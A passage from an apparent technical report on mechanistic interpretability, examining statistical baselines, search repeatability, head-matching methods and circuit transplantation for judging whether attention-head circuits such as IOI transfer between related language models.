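| The whole model | 0.4 | 0.01 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| The same eight layers | 1.6 | 0.04 | 1 in 500 |
| The same layers, with ten heads in one of them | 3.4 | 0.09 | 1 in 15 |

The same six heads are therefore either overwhelming or weak evidence, depending on the baseline. The last baseline is the safest, and a short program can compute it by shuffling the heads within each layer thousands of times and counting the matches each time.

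Siblings with shared weights start with the same heads in the same places, so overlap above chance is weak evidence that they share a circuit. In separately trained siblings, head numbers are arbitrary, so the two lists may overlap no more than the layer-matched baseline even if both models have the same circuit. Testing for overlap above chance is therefore usually the wrong comparison for those models, and one of the matching methods described below should be used instead.

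### How well a search repeats itself

A search of one model would rarely return exactly the same 20 heads on a new sample of prompts. To find the ceiling, researchers can split their prompts into two separate sets and search each model twice, once with each set. If two searches of one model share R heads, one way to rescale the between-model count is

(shared heads − chance) / (R − chance)

This gives 0 for a match no better than chance and 1 for a match as good as a repeat search. With the eight-layer baseline of 1.6, the six shared heads in the example could mean quite different things:

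| Heads shared by two searches of one model | Their Jaccard overlap | Rescaled score for six shared heads |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| 13 of 20 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| 7 of 20 | 0.21 | 0.82 |

If repeated searches on the same model always find the same 20 heads, an overlap of only six between the original and fine-tuned models means that fine-tuning has replaced most of the circuit. If repeated searches share 13 heads, the circuit has still changed, but less than the overlap of six would suggest on its own. If they share only seven, there is little evidence that the circuit has changed.

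The ceiling of 13 shared heads matters even more when the count is higher. If the two models shared 12 heads instead of six, their Jaccard overlap would be 0.43. Two searches of the same model would overlap by only 0.48, so the search would barely distinguish the two models, although 0.43 alone might suggest that more than half of the circuit is new. The overlaps that Pandere and colleagues found between base and instruct models also need to be compared with the overlap between repeated searches of the same model.

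One model may also give more repeatable results than the other. Let p be the probability that a search of the source model returns a particular head, and q the probability that a search of the target model returns it. If the searches are independent, two searches of the source share Σp² heads on average, where the sum runs over all heads. Two searches of the target share Σq², and one search of each shares Σpq. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

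Σpq ≤ √(Σp² × Σq²)

If searches of the source model share 13 heads and searches of the target model share nine, the ceiling is √(13 × 9), or about 10.8 heads.

### How repeatable published searches are

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) used EAP-IG to find circuits made of connections and measured how repeatable those circuits were. They varied the prompts in three ways: resampling the original prompts 100 times with replacement, generating new datasets of the same kind, and rewording the prompts. The table shows the average Jaccard overlap between the resulting circuits.

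| Task and model | Resampled prompts | New datasets | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

On a third task, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, the overlap under resampling was 0.66 and 0.69 in the Llama models and 1.00 in GPT-2 small. The average across all tasks and models was 0.56. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum overlap for calling a circuit stable, and only the agreement circuit in GPT-2 small reached it under resampling.

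The lowest numbers probably make circuit discovery look worse than it is. With resampled IOI prompts, the Llama circuits gave a different answer from the full model 66% to 69% of the time, compared with 15% to 22% for new datasets, so the unstable circuits also didn't work. They were probably tiny too, since the IOI circuits had between three and 12 connections when Méloux and colleagues tried seven settings on the instruct model. Two circuits of seven connections that share five of them overlap by only 5/9, or 0.56.

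Part of the instability comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues patched every connection in GPT-2 small directly and found that a connection's effect varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about half its average. With plain attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. The error in the average effect shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, but connections near the cut-off will still move in and out of the circuit.

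Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduced the instability with a better estimate, called CEAP. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient between the two prompts by the total change in the activation. This gives every step between the prompts the same weight, although the activation may change much more in some steps than in others. CEAP instead multiplies each step's gradient by the change in the activation during that step, then adds the results. For example, if the activation changes by 0.1 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 4, and by 0.9 in the second, where the gradient is 0, EAP-IG gives a score of 2 × 1 = 2, while CEAP gives 4 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9 = 0.4.

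A comparison of CEAP and EAP-IG covered four GPT-2 and Pythia models, with four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task. Circuits from repeated CEAP searches overlapped at least as much as those from repeated EAP-IG searches, and the two methods' circuits were about equally faithful. A more repeatable search raises the ceiling on the overlap between two models' circuits, which makes real differences between the models easier to see.

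They also found that the wording of the prompts can greatly affect which circuit is found. When they searched GPT-2 small for a separate circuit for each sentence in the agreement task, the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost nothing across groups. If researchers used one group of templates for the source model and the other for the target model, they could find almost no overlap even if the models were identical. Both searches therefore have to use the same mixture of templates.

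### How analysts' choices change the circuit

Another competent researcher might choose different search settings, and repeating a search with new prompts doesn't show how that would affect the result. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested this for IOI in GPT-2 small by varying seven choices, including the search method, the type of ablation, the performance score and the threshold that determines the circuit's size. All the options came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit.

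The average overlap between two of these circuits was 0.14, and half of all pairs overlapped by 0.04 or less. Mahale compares these figures with the overlap of two random circuits of k connections each in a model with E connections:

expected Jaccard overlap ≈ k / (2E − k)

With E = 32,491 and k = 200, the median circuit size, this gives 0.003. The average overlap was 45 times higher, so the circuits were clearly related even though most pairs had little in common.

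But much of the disagreement came from differences in size. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and the overlap between two circuits can't exceed the smaller size divided by the larger. Mahale's counts imply that in 58% of the pairs, one circuit was at least ten times as large as the other, which limits their overlap to 0.1. The low median therefore shows mainly that defensible settings lead to circuits of very different sizes. It is weaker evidence about whether two searches for circuits of the same size would agree.

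When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, two analyses still differed 27% of the time on whether the circuit was mainly in the early, middle or late layers, while random circuits differed 38% of the time. Mahale's single-author preprint covers one model and one task, but it is a good reason to fix the settings and the circuit size before comparing two models.

Settings can affect which connections a method finds even when the circuits are closer in size. For the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues changed how EAP-IG combined the scores from different prompts and how it replaced activations. One version returned 28 connections and the other returned ten, with only three in common.

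These studies all measured connections, and lists of heads are usually more repeatable. Li and Subramani found a separate circuit of heads and MLP blocks for each of 1,000 prompts per task. In the median case, 89% of the components in a prompt's circuit also appeared in at least half of the other circuits for that task. This suggests that a ceiling for heads would be higher than one for connections, but it can't replace a measured ceiling because comparing circuits across prompts isn't the same as repeating a whole search.

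### Different circuits that do the same work

A low overlap can also be misleading because several circuits may carry out the same computation in one model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied how five Pythia models copy a word from earlier in a random sequence. For example, the right answer after "A B C D … A B C" is "D". The researchers sorted words into four bands by how common they were in the training text, then searched for the circuit three times in each band, using new words each time.

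In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different bands overlapped by 0.37 on average, but circuits from two searches within the same band overlapped by only 0.39. The low overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words in different ways. In all five models, the gap between the two figures was between 0.01 and 0.03. This gap was statistically reliable, but only about as large as the ordinary variation in overlap between repeat searches.

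Makou and colleagues then tested the connections that seemed specific to one band, such as rare words, by adding them to the connections found in every condition. The additions improved copying of words from other bands 81% to 97% as much as they improved copying of words from their own band. Adding the same number of random connections did almost nothing. In a separate test, the researchers built small transformers that used different components for two rules, and the same analysis detected the difference. An inability to detect differences is therefore unlikely to explain the similar results for rare and common words.

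In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words got 92% of the more common words right, but circuits found with more common words got only 72% of the rarer ones right. The circuits found with rarer words were larger, which probably explains much of the gap.

The repeat searches also found the connections shared by all the conditions more consistently than the band-specific ones. Of the shared connections, 57% to 82% appeared in all three searches, compared with 1% or 2% of the band-specific ones. Keeping only the connections found in most searches raised the circuits' accuracy by about five points. Researchers comparing two models could similarly run three or more searches in each model and compare only the heads found in most of that model's searches.

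Other variations in the prompts do seem to change the mechanism. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made 32 variants of four tasks, for example by using three names instead of two in IOI. They tested whether the circuit for one variant also worked on another, using GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Result for a pair of variants | Number of pairs | Median Jaccard overlap |
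|---|---|---|
| Each circuit works on the other variant | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one of the two circuits does | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither does | 7 | 0.45 |

The overlap hardly distinguishes the first two groups. One of the clearest failures was on a task where the models had to say which object was in a given box. In Qwen, the circuit for the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on prompts about that object, but only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. Rai and colleagues estimated their margin of error by resampling the test prompts without repeating the search, so some of the smaller failures may be due to an unlucky search.

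A mixed set of prompts can hide such differences. When Rai and colleagues searched for a circuit in Llama using a dataset that was half addition and half box questions, they found one that worked well on both tasks, although the circuit found for each task alone failed on the other. If a model uses different mechanisms for different kinds of IOI prompts, a circuit found with a mixed dataset may also combine them. Two models could then appear to differ because they rely on these mechanisms to different degrees.

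Mahale disputes that different circuits in one model are interchangeable. On IOI, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of sentences, hardly more than their accuracies alone would produce (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for such agreement, was 0.015). But many of these circuits were very poor, and the smallest were right only about half the time. Two circuits that barely do the task would disagree on individual sentences whatever mechanism they came from. Makou and colleagues' circuits are a better test of whether working circuits are interchangeable, because all except those for the smallest model kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy.

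### Components that every task uses

An overlap well above chance can still be uninformative if the shared components have nothing to do with the task. Li and Subramani compared the circuits for six tasks, including IOI, addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. With EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks in the same model overlapped by 0.56 on average. Disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than disabling another task's circuit did.

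If circuits for two different tasks in one model overlap by 0.56, the same overlap between two sibling models' IOI circuits is very weak evidence that the models share a mechanism specific to IOI. Both searches might be finding parts that the models need for every task.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. Of these, 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of the heads, L4.H10, was an attention sink that mostly attended to the start of the text. The other two attended to relevant words in every task.

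In the two Gemma 2 models, over 90% of the circuits' components were MLP blocks, which alone would produce a high overlap. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, so two circuits that each contained 20 of them, chosen at random, would share about 15 (20 × 20 / 26), for a Jaccard overlap of roughly 0.6. The chance baseline therefore has to match component type as well as layer, and reporting the overlap of heads separately helps.

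Some heads are general-purpose, such as the universal heads that Bair and colleagues found in the first two layers of Llama and Qwen models. To control for them, researchers can run the same search for other tasks in both models. They can then check whether the source model's IOI circuit is more similar to the target model's IOI circuit than to the target's circuits for other tasks.

In the invented example, suppose the source model's IOI circuit shares six heads with the target's IOI circuit and five with the target's arithmetic circuit. Nearly all of the match would be unrelated to names. Suppose also that four of the six shared heads appear in the circuits for every task tested. Without those four, each IOI circuit has 16 heads, and the two circuits share two. Two random lists of 16 heads drawn from the same eight layers would share two or more 27% of the time, so this overlap would be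 no real evidence that the heads specific to IOI had stayed in place.

Excluding every head that a second task uses would be a mistake, though. Merullo and colleagues found that GPT-2 medium also uses 78% of its IOI heads to name an object's colour. The two tasks plausibly share some steps, so the shared heads could perform part of each. The best controls therefore include a similar task and an unrelated one, such as arithmetic. Heads shared only with the similar task may be part of a common algorithm, while heads that arithmetic also uses are more likely to be general-purpose.

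Li and Subramani tested whether the components left after removing the shared ones were specific to their task. They were for addition, where disabling them removed 95% of the model's accuracy on that task but only 25% of its accuracy on the others. For each of the other five tasks, disabling the remaining components reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more. So the components that remain after removing the shared ones may not be the task's circuit.

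Their results also depend on the search method. They repeated the analysis with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a different way of tracing importance back through the model. For the same task in the same model, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits overlapped by only 0.23, less than half the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. This is another reason to use the same method in both models.

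### Comparing circuits by depth

When two models have different numbers of layers or heads, their layer and head positions don't correspond, so researchers can't count matches. The simplest alternative is to compare relative depth. For example, if the source circuit is in layers 16 to 23 of 32 and the target circuit is in layers 20 to 29 of 40, both run from 50% to just over 70% of the way through their models. If the circuits have the same number of heads, researchers can sort each circuit's heads from shallowest to deepest, pair them in order, and average the differences in relative depth. An average difference of 3 percentage points is about one layer in the 32-layer model.

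A match in depth is weak evidence unless the IOI circuits in the two models are closer in depth to each other than to circuits for other tasks. Li and Subramani found that most of the components in their circuits were in the later layers, so two unrelated circuits will often be at similar depths.

Comparing relative depth can also miss a real match, because one model may do in two layers what another does in five, or start the same steps later. Relative depth also doesn't show what the heads do.

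### Matching heads by what they attend to

A more informative approach is to pair heads by how similar their attention patterns are, as Bali and colleagues did for models trained from different seeds. Researchers can do the same for models of different shapes by letting each head match heads in any layer. If the tokenizers differ, they first have to add up the attention within each word so that the patterns have the same length.

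Many heads usually attend mostly to the first token, so their attention patterns look alike. Leaving out that token makes the comparison fairer, as does subtracting each head's similarity to the other heads in its own model.

This method doesn't examine the head's output. Two heads that both attend from the final "to" to "Mary" may have opposite effects on the logit for "Mary", as name movers and negative name movers do. Matching heads by role therefore requires further tests. For a name mover, researchers can check whether the head's output raises the logit of whichever name it attends to, and whether patching the S-inhibition heads changes where it attends. These tests work across architectures, but they only find roles that researchers have thought to test for.

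### Matching heads by their weights

Weights don't depend on the choice of sentences. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, match heads by weight in order to blend separately trained models. Their procedure for heads has four steps:

1. Find the rotation that best lines up the second model's residual stream with the first's, using the weights that read from and write to it.
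2. For every head, multiply the query and key matrices to get QK, which determines where the head attends. Multiply the value and output matrices to get OV, which determines what it writes.
3. Apply the rotation to the second model's QK and OV, then calculate the difference between head i in the first model and head j in the second.
4. Within each layer, pair the heads one to one so that the total difference is as small as possible.

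The difference in step 3 is

cost(i, j) = ‖QK_i − QK_j‖² + ‖OV_i − OV_j‖²

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. Using the products matters because a head's separate matrices can change without any change in its behaviour. For example, doubling all the values and halving the output matrix has no effect. The method can also line up models whose residual streams have different widths.

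One-to-one matching can still fail. Theus and colleagues point out that a head can be split into two heads with the same QK and a share of the OV each:

head(QK, OV) = head(QK, α·OV) + head(QK, (1 − α)·OV)

If one model has a single name mover head and another has two that each contribute half the effect, the method can pair that head with only one of them. Matching within layers also misses a head that plays the same role one layer later. Many current models, including Llama and Qwen, rotate the queries and keys by an amount that depends on position in the text. The plain QK product leaves out this rotation, so it may miss a previous token head, whose attention depends almost entirely on distance.

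Another approach is to compare how heads connect to one another within each model, which avoids lining up the two residual streams. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, measure how much the directions that one head writes to overlap with the directions that a later head reads from:

PK = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θ_m

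Here θ are the angles between the two sets of directions, and m is the number of dimensions per head. In GPT-2 small, m is 64, so PK ranges from 0 for no overlap to 64 for complete overlap. Random directions in the 768-dimensional residual stream would give an average PK of 64 × 64 / 768, or about 5.3. Yamagiwa and colleagues also use random directions as their reference.

Their method used only the weights to recover several known links in the IOI circuit, such as the one from S-inhibition head L8.H10 to the queries of name mover L9.H6. It also gave useful results for IOI heads in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. If a candidate S-inhibition head in the target model has an unusually strong link to a candidate name mover, that is evidence that both heads were identified correctly.

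But a strong link shows only that one head could pass information to another, not that it does so on IOI sentences. Some heads also have strong links to many others. In GPT-2 small, L4.H7 scored highly with many later heads, although it isn't one of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit.

Whichever method researchers use to pair the heads, they should do it before looking at which heads are in the circuits. If they choose the pairs that make the two circuits look most alike, the number of matches will be high even for unrelated circuits. After pairing the heads, they can count how many heads in the source circuit have partners in the target circuit. To get a chance baseline, they can shuffle the pairing within each layer and count again.

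## Running the old circuit in the new model

The direct test is to apply the source model's list of heads unchanged to the target model, run this transplanted circuit, and measure how much of the behaviour it keeps. Overlap between two lists of heads is only indirect evidence, and in Owusu and colleagues' tests it didn't predict which transplanted circuits would fail.

### Setting up the test

Suppose the source model is GPT-2 small and the target is a version that someone has fine-tuned on medical text. A test for IOI could go as follows:

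1. Run the source circuit in GPT-2 small on new sentences and measure its faithfulness. A circuit that explains little of the source model's behaviour isn't worth transplanting.
2. In the fine-tuned model, leave the same heads working and replace the output of every other head with its output on the corrupted sentence. These outputs have to come from the fine-tuned model itself.
3. On the same sentences, measure the faithfulness of the fine-tuned model's native circuit, of random circuits, and of GPT-2 small's circuit for a different task, all with the same number of heads.
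4. Repeat the measurements at several circuit sizes, adding heads in the order in which each search ranked them.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) proposes drawing many random circuits and measuring what share of them the circuit beats. It also proposes a test of "partial necessity", which requires that, with at least a chosen probability, removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one. Both tests are useful for a transplant, since the old heads might be able to do the task in the target model even if that model normally relies on other heads.

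As in a fresh search, the random circuits should match the transplanted one by layer as well as size. Matching by layer can change the result a lot. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports the effect of ablating large groups of heads that help models continue repeated text, with random groups for comparison. In GPT-Neo, ablating random groups of the same size destroyed 63.5% of this ability, while ablating random groups that also matched by layer destroyed 97.1%.

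Layer matching stops working when the circuit is very large. In Pythia-2.8B, the group had 443 of 1,024 heads, including more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so any layer-matched control had to reuse some of them. The control shared 222 heads with the group and destroyed almost as much (90.5% against 97.1%), so its result is hard to interpret. A control made only of heads outside the group destroyed 2.9%.

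A circuit for another task is often a harder baseline to beat than a random circuit. When Rai and colleagues ran circuits on the wrong task in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on questions about which object is in a box, but the box circuit scored 0.50 on IOI, where the IOI circuit scored 1.06. With plain attribution patching, the IOI circuit scored 0.62 on continuing a repeated sequence, close to the 0.68 scored by that task's own circuit. The two tasks probably both use induction heads. A transplanted circuit with a faithfulness of 0.5 might therefore contain nothing specific to the behaviour under study.

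Rai and colleagues compared prompt variants within one model, but their test for transfer also works between two models. They subtract the borrowed circuit's faithfulness from the native circuit's and count the transfer as a failure only if the difference exceeds their margin of error. They also test both directions. If the target model's circuit works in the source model but the source model's circuit fails in the target, the target probably uses the source circuit's components plus some others, as Goat-7B seems to do for entity tracking.

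In a similar model that was trained separately, the unchanged list of heads does little better than a layer-matched random circuit, so researchers can't tell from its failure whether the new model has heads that play the same roles. They first have to translate the list, for instance by pairing the heads of the two models.

### The recovered share

A simple way to combine the scores is

recovered share = (transplanted − random) / (native − random)

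Suppose the transplanted circuit has a faithfulness of 0.55, the native circuit 0.85 and the average random circuit 0.10. The recovered share is (0.55 − 0.10) / (0.85 − 0.10) = 0.60, so the old list of heads gives 60% of the improvement over a random circuit that a fresh search gives. If the source model's arithmetic circuit scores 0.40 on the name task, replacing the random score with 0.40 lowers the share to 0.15 / 0.45, or 0.33. Most of the transplanted circuit's success would then come from components that arithmetic also needs.

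The share also depends on the size of the circuit. The next table extends the invented example to other sizes.

| Heads kept | Native | Transplanted | Random | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| 5% | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The 2% circuit shows that the heads that matter most in the source model are mostly not the ones that matter most in the target. Someone who reported only the 20% circuit would miss this and conclude that the circuit had transferred almost completely. The top row is the relevant one for a probe or an edit on a few heads.

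The recovered share is unreliable when the native circuit barely beats the random ones. Suppose the native circuit scores 0.14, the transplanted one 0.12 and random circuits 0.10. The recovered share is then 0.50. If a new sample of prompts moved the transplanted score to 0.15, the share would rise to 1.25, and at 0.09 it would fall to −0.25. None of these values would measure transfer, because the search hasn't found a working circuit to compare with.

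Rai and colleagues give a real example, though they divide by the native score without subtracting a random one. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, plain attribution patching found a circuit for the box questions with a faithfulness of only 0.25. A circuit from a dataset that mixed box questions with IOI scored 0.62 on the same questions, so it looked 2.5 times as good as the native circuit. With EAP-IG, the two scores were 0.80 and 0.82, so the apparent advantage came from a poor search. Rai and colleagues warn that the height of such inflated curves isn't meaningful.

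It is therefore best to report the separate scores alongside the share, and to calculate the share only if the native circuit beats nearly all the random ones by much more than the noise. A share well above 1 also needs explaining, because it can mean that the fresh search found a poor circuit or that the transplanted circuit leaves out heads that make the right answer less likely.

### Learning a translation between two models

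*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment* (Shao et al., April 2026) presents a method for transferring a circuit between models of different sizes, whose head indices don't correspond. The method learns how strongly each component in the source model maps to each component in the target model, rather than pairing heads one to one.

1. **Source scores.** Attribution patching gives every head and MLP block in the source model a score for the task. The 1-billion-parameter Llama-3 model has 528 components, so this is a row s of 528 numbers.
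2. **Learned matrix.** Multiplying s by a matrix W gives a predicted score for each of the target model's components. For the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 700 components, W has 528 × 700 = 369,600 entries.
3. **Soft mask.** A sigmoid function turns each predicted score into a number m between 0 and 1.
4. **Blended run.** The target model runs on the corrupted prompt, with each component's output replaced by a mixture:

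   output = m × (output on the clean prompt) + (1 − m) × (output in the corrupted run)

   A component with m = 0.9 gets mostly its clean output, and one with m = 0.1 mostly its corrupted one.
5. **Loss.** Training adjusts W to minimize

   KL(P_clean ‖ P_blended) + λ × (average of m)

The first term measures how far the blended run's predictions are from the target model's normal ones. The second penalizes large masks, since setting every m to 1 would restore the normal predictions without selecting anything. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

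To test the result, Shao and colleagues rank the target model's components by predicted score, keep the top ones, and measure faithfulness in the usual way. In the hardest setting, which they call zero-shot, they train W on five tasks and test it on a sixth.

The summary score, taken from Mueller and colleagues, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it, and join the points with straight lines. A circuit that recovers nothing until every component is working has a faithfulness of 0 at 50% and 1 at 100%, so its area is 0.5 × (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.25. A score of 0.25 therefore means no success, and an untrained matrix scored 0.25 on every task.

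| Task | Direct attribution in the 3B model | Zero-shot alignment | Alignment with scrambled source scores | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 2.0 |
| Colour questions | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 1.05 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 26 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.25 | undefined |
| Science questions, easy | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Science questions, hard | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
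| Average | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 1.5 |

The zero-shot circuits did better on average than circuits found directly in the 3B model, but mainly because direct attribution worked badly there. It did hardly better than chance on IOI and both arithmetic tasks. The recovered shares, calculated here from the other columns, range from 0.57 to 26, and the share for subtraction is undefined because the formula divides by zero. On the three tasks where direct attribution found a usable circuit, the shares are 0.57 to 1.05, which is still a respectable result.

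These scores, like Owusu and colleagues' averages over all sizes, are little help in judging small circuits. A circuit could score 0.44 even if it recovered nothing when keeping up to 20% of the components and just under half when keeping 50%.

### What the alignment depends on

Shao and colleagues ran several controls on the 1B to 3B pair. Shuffling the source scores before multiplying them by the trained matrix cut the zero-shot average from 0.44 to 0.30, and shuffling the columns of the matrix cut it to 0.27. The method therefore depends on both which source components matter and which target components they map to. A fixed matrix that linked each source layer to the two nearest target layers by relative depth scored 0.25 on every task. That is some evidence against relying on depth alone, although this matrix can't distinguish heads within a layer.

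None of these controls tests whether the transferred information is specific to the task. The source scores for all six tasks probably include components that most tasks need, and W could learn where their counterparts are in the target model. Shuffling would destroy that information as well. A better control would feed W the source model's arithmetic scores and test the resulting circuit on IOI. If it worked as well as the circuit predicted from the IOI scores, the method would be transferring general-purpose components.

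The matrix is also trained on the target model's own behaviour. When all the training examples come from one task, the source scores may hardly vary, and the matrix can then learn a good mask for the target model whatever the source model does. The zero-shot results are therefore the most informative. Replacing the matrix with a small neural network raised the average from 0.38 to 0.50 when the training and test tasks were the same, but lowered it from 0.44 to 0.32 in the zero-shot setting, which supports this concern.

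Success is therefore evidence that researchers can learn a correspondence between the two models' components, and that it carries over to new tasks. It isn't evidence that heads with the same indices do the same job, a claim that can't be stated for models of different shapes. It also doesn't show that paired components have the same role, because W can spread one source head's score over many target components. Training W takes many runs of the target model, so the method saves computation only when researchers reuse W for several tasks.

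The next table gives the averages for all the Llama and Qwen pairs.

| Source and target | Random | Direct attribution | Zero-shot alignment | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
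| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

Shao and colleagues conclude that transfer gets harder as the gap in size grows, but the Llama rows are weak evidence for this. Between the first and second rows, the aligned score rose slightly, and the share fell only because direct attribution worked much better in the 8B model. The smaller gap from 3B to 8B also gave a worse result than the larger one from 1B to 8B. However, the aligned score did fall between the first two pairs with two other ways of scoring the components, from 0.37 to 0.32 and from 0.46 to 0.37.

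The Qwen results are much clearer, because direct attribution found good circuits there and the aligned ones barely beat chance. Shao and colleagues' recovery ratio makes the aligned circuits look better than they are, since it divides the aligned score by the direct one without first subtracting the random score of 0.25. They report that the best alignment from Qwen-2.5 0.5B to 1.5B recovered 27.8% on the colour questions, but with the random score subtracted it recovered 6%. For some pairs, scrambled source scores did better than the real ones. From Qwen-2.5 0.5B to 3B, scrambled scores from one of the scoring methods reached 0.60 on the colour questions, while the best real alignment reached 0.36.

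A failed alignment doesn't show that the circuit is absent. Between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, the zero-shot score on IOI was 0.25, exactly chance, while the native circuit in GPT-2 medium scored 1.42. Yet Merullo and colleagues found the main IOI roles in GPT-2 medium. This method missed them, perhaps because GPT-2 models mostly can't do the other five training tasks.

### Heads that matter but don't carry the computation

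Faithfulness tests whether a set of heads is enough to produce the behaviour. It doesn't show what each head does, so a claim that two heads have the same role needs separate evidence. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested how much the usual evidence shows in three instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B). The tasks were arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times, with 25 prompts for each.

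Quirke separates four kinds of evidence:

- **Necessity:** ablating the head hurts this task more than the others.
- **Decodability:** a simple classifier can read from the head's output which task or operation the prompt asks for.
- **Reversal:** after the ablation, putting the head's original output back repairs the damage on the same prompt.
- **Transfer to another prompt:** copying the head's output from a prompt that asks for one operation into a prompt that asks for another makes the model perform the first operation.

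On clock times, Qwen's leading head was L0.H0. Ablating the top five heads made the right answer about 6.5 times less likely, with much smaller effects on the other tasks. Restoring L0.H0's output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the ablation damage. The head carried information about the prompt in general, rather than specifically about the operation. When Quirke copied its output from a prompt about adding hours into one about subtracting them, the answer that addition would give became 3.4 times more likely. When both prompts asked for the same operation, the source prompt's answer rose even more, by a factor of 3.8.

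Other heads failed more clearly. The last column of the table shows the change in the log-probability of the answer that the source prompt's operation would produce.

| Model and task | Head | Damage repaired on the same prompt | Effect in another prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | L0.H0 | 82% | +1.21 (control +1.34) |
| Llama, digits | L0.H5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparing numbers | L8.H11 | 95% | −0.21 |
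| Llama, comparing numbers | L6.H4 | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | L25.H12 | 102% | +0.001 |

None of the heads that Quirke tested passed all four tests, but the full set of controls covers only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and task. The test may also be too weak to detect a real effect. In Qwen, a known task vector raised success on comparison questions from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but it never overrode a prompt that asked for the opposite. In small transformers trained for the purpose, the intervention could override the instruction in only one of three seeds. The other two had no compact signal to copy, so they weren't a fair test.

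A single head may also fail because others still carry the original instruction. Gao and Gao needed groups of 20 or more heads to get a clear effect in some models, so copying one of those heads into a new prompt would probably change nothing. Quirke's result is therefore good evidence that the first three tests don't imply the fourth, but weaker evidence that these heads don't help choose the operation.

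### What a shared role requires

Quirke's "transfer" is between two prompts in one model, whereas this report is about whether a circuit transfers between two models. Either kind of transfer can occur without the other. A head could fail to carry an operation into a new prompt and still do the same job in a base model and its fine-tuned version. Two models could also each have a head that passes Quirke's fourth test, but for different operations.

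But the study does raise the standard for saying that two heads share a role. If ablating L7.H3 in GPT-2 small and L7.H0 in the Chinese model CPM lowers IOI performance in both, that shows only that both heads are needed. Finding the same information in both heads' outputs, or restoring performance in both models, reveals little more about what the heads do. To learn that, researchers have to predict what each head's output should change, then test the prediction in both models on new prompts with the same controls.

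Wang and colleagues patched position and name information in the S-inhibition heads and showed that heads can meet this standard. To claim that heads in another model play the same role, researchers would need to find the same pattern there, where the answer flips only when they reverse the position information. They should also copy outputs from a sentence with different names but the same order, and the model should still choose the right name.

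For each task, Quirke's searches also list five heads in each of three models. No head index appears in more than one model's list for the same task, as one would expect for models from different developers. Even for the same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Bhardia and colleagues' top head for comparing numbers, L15.H4, isn't among Quirke's five.

### Which results permit which claims

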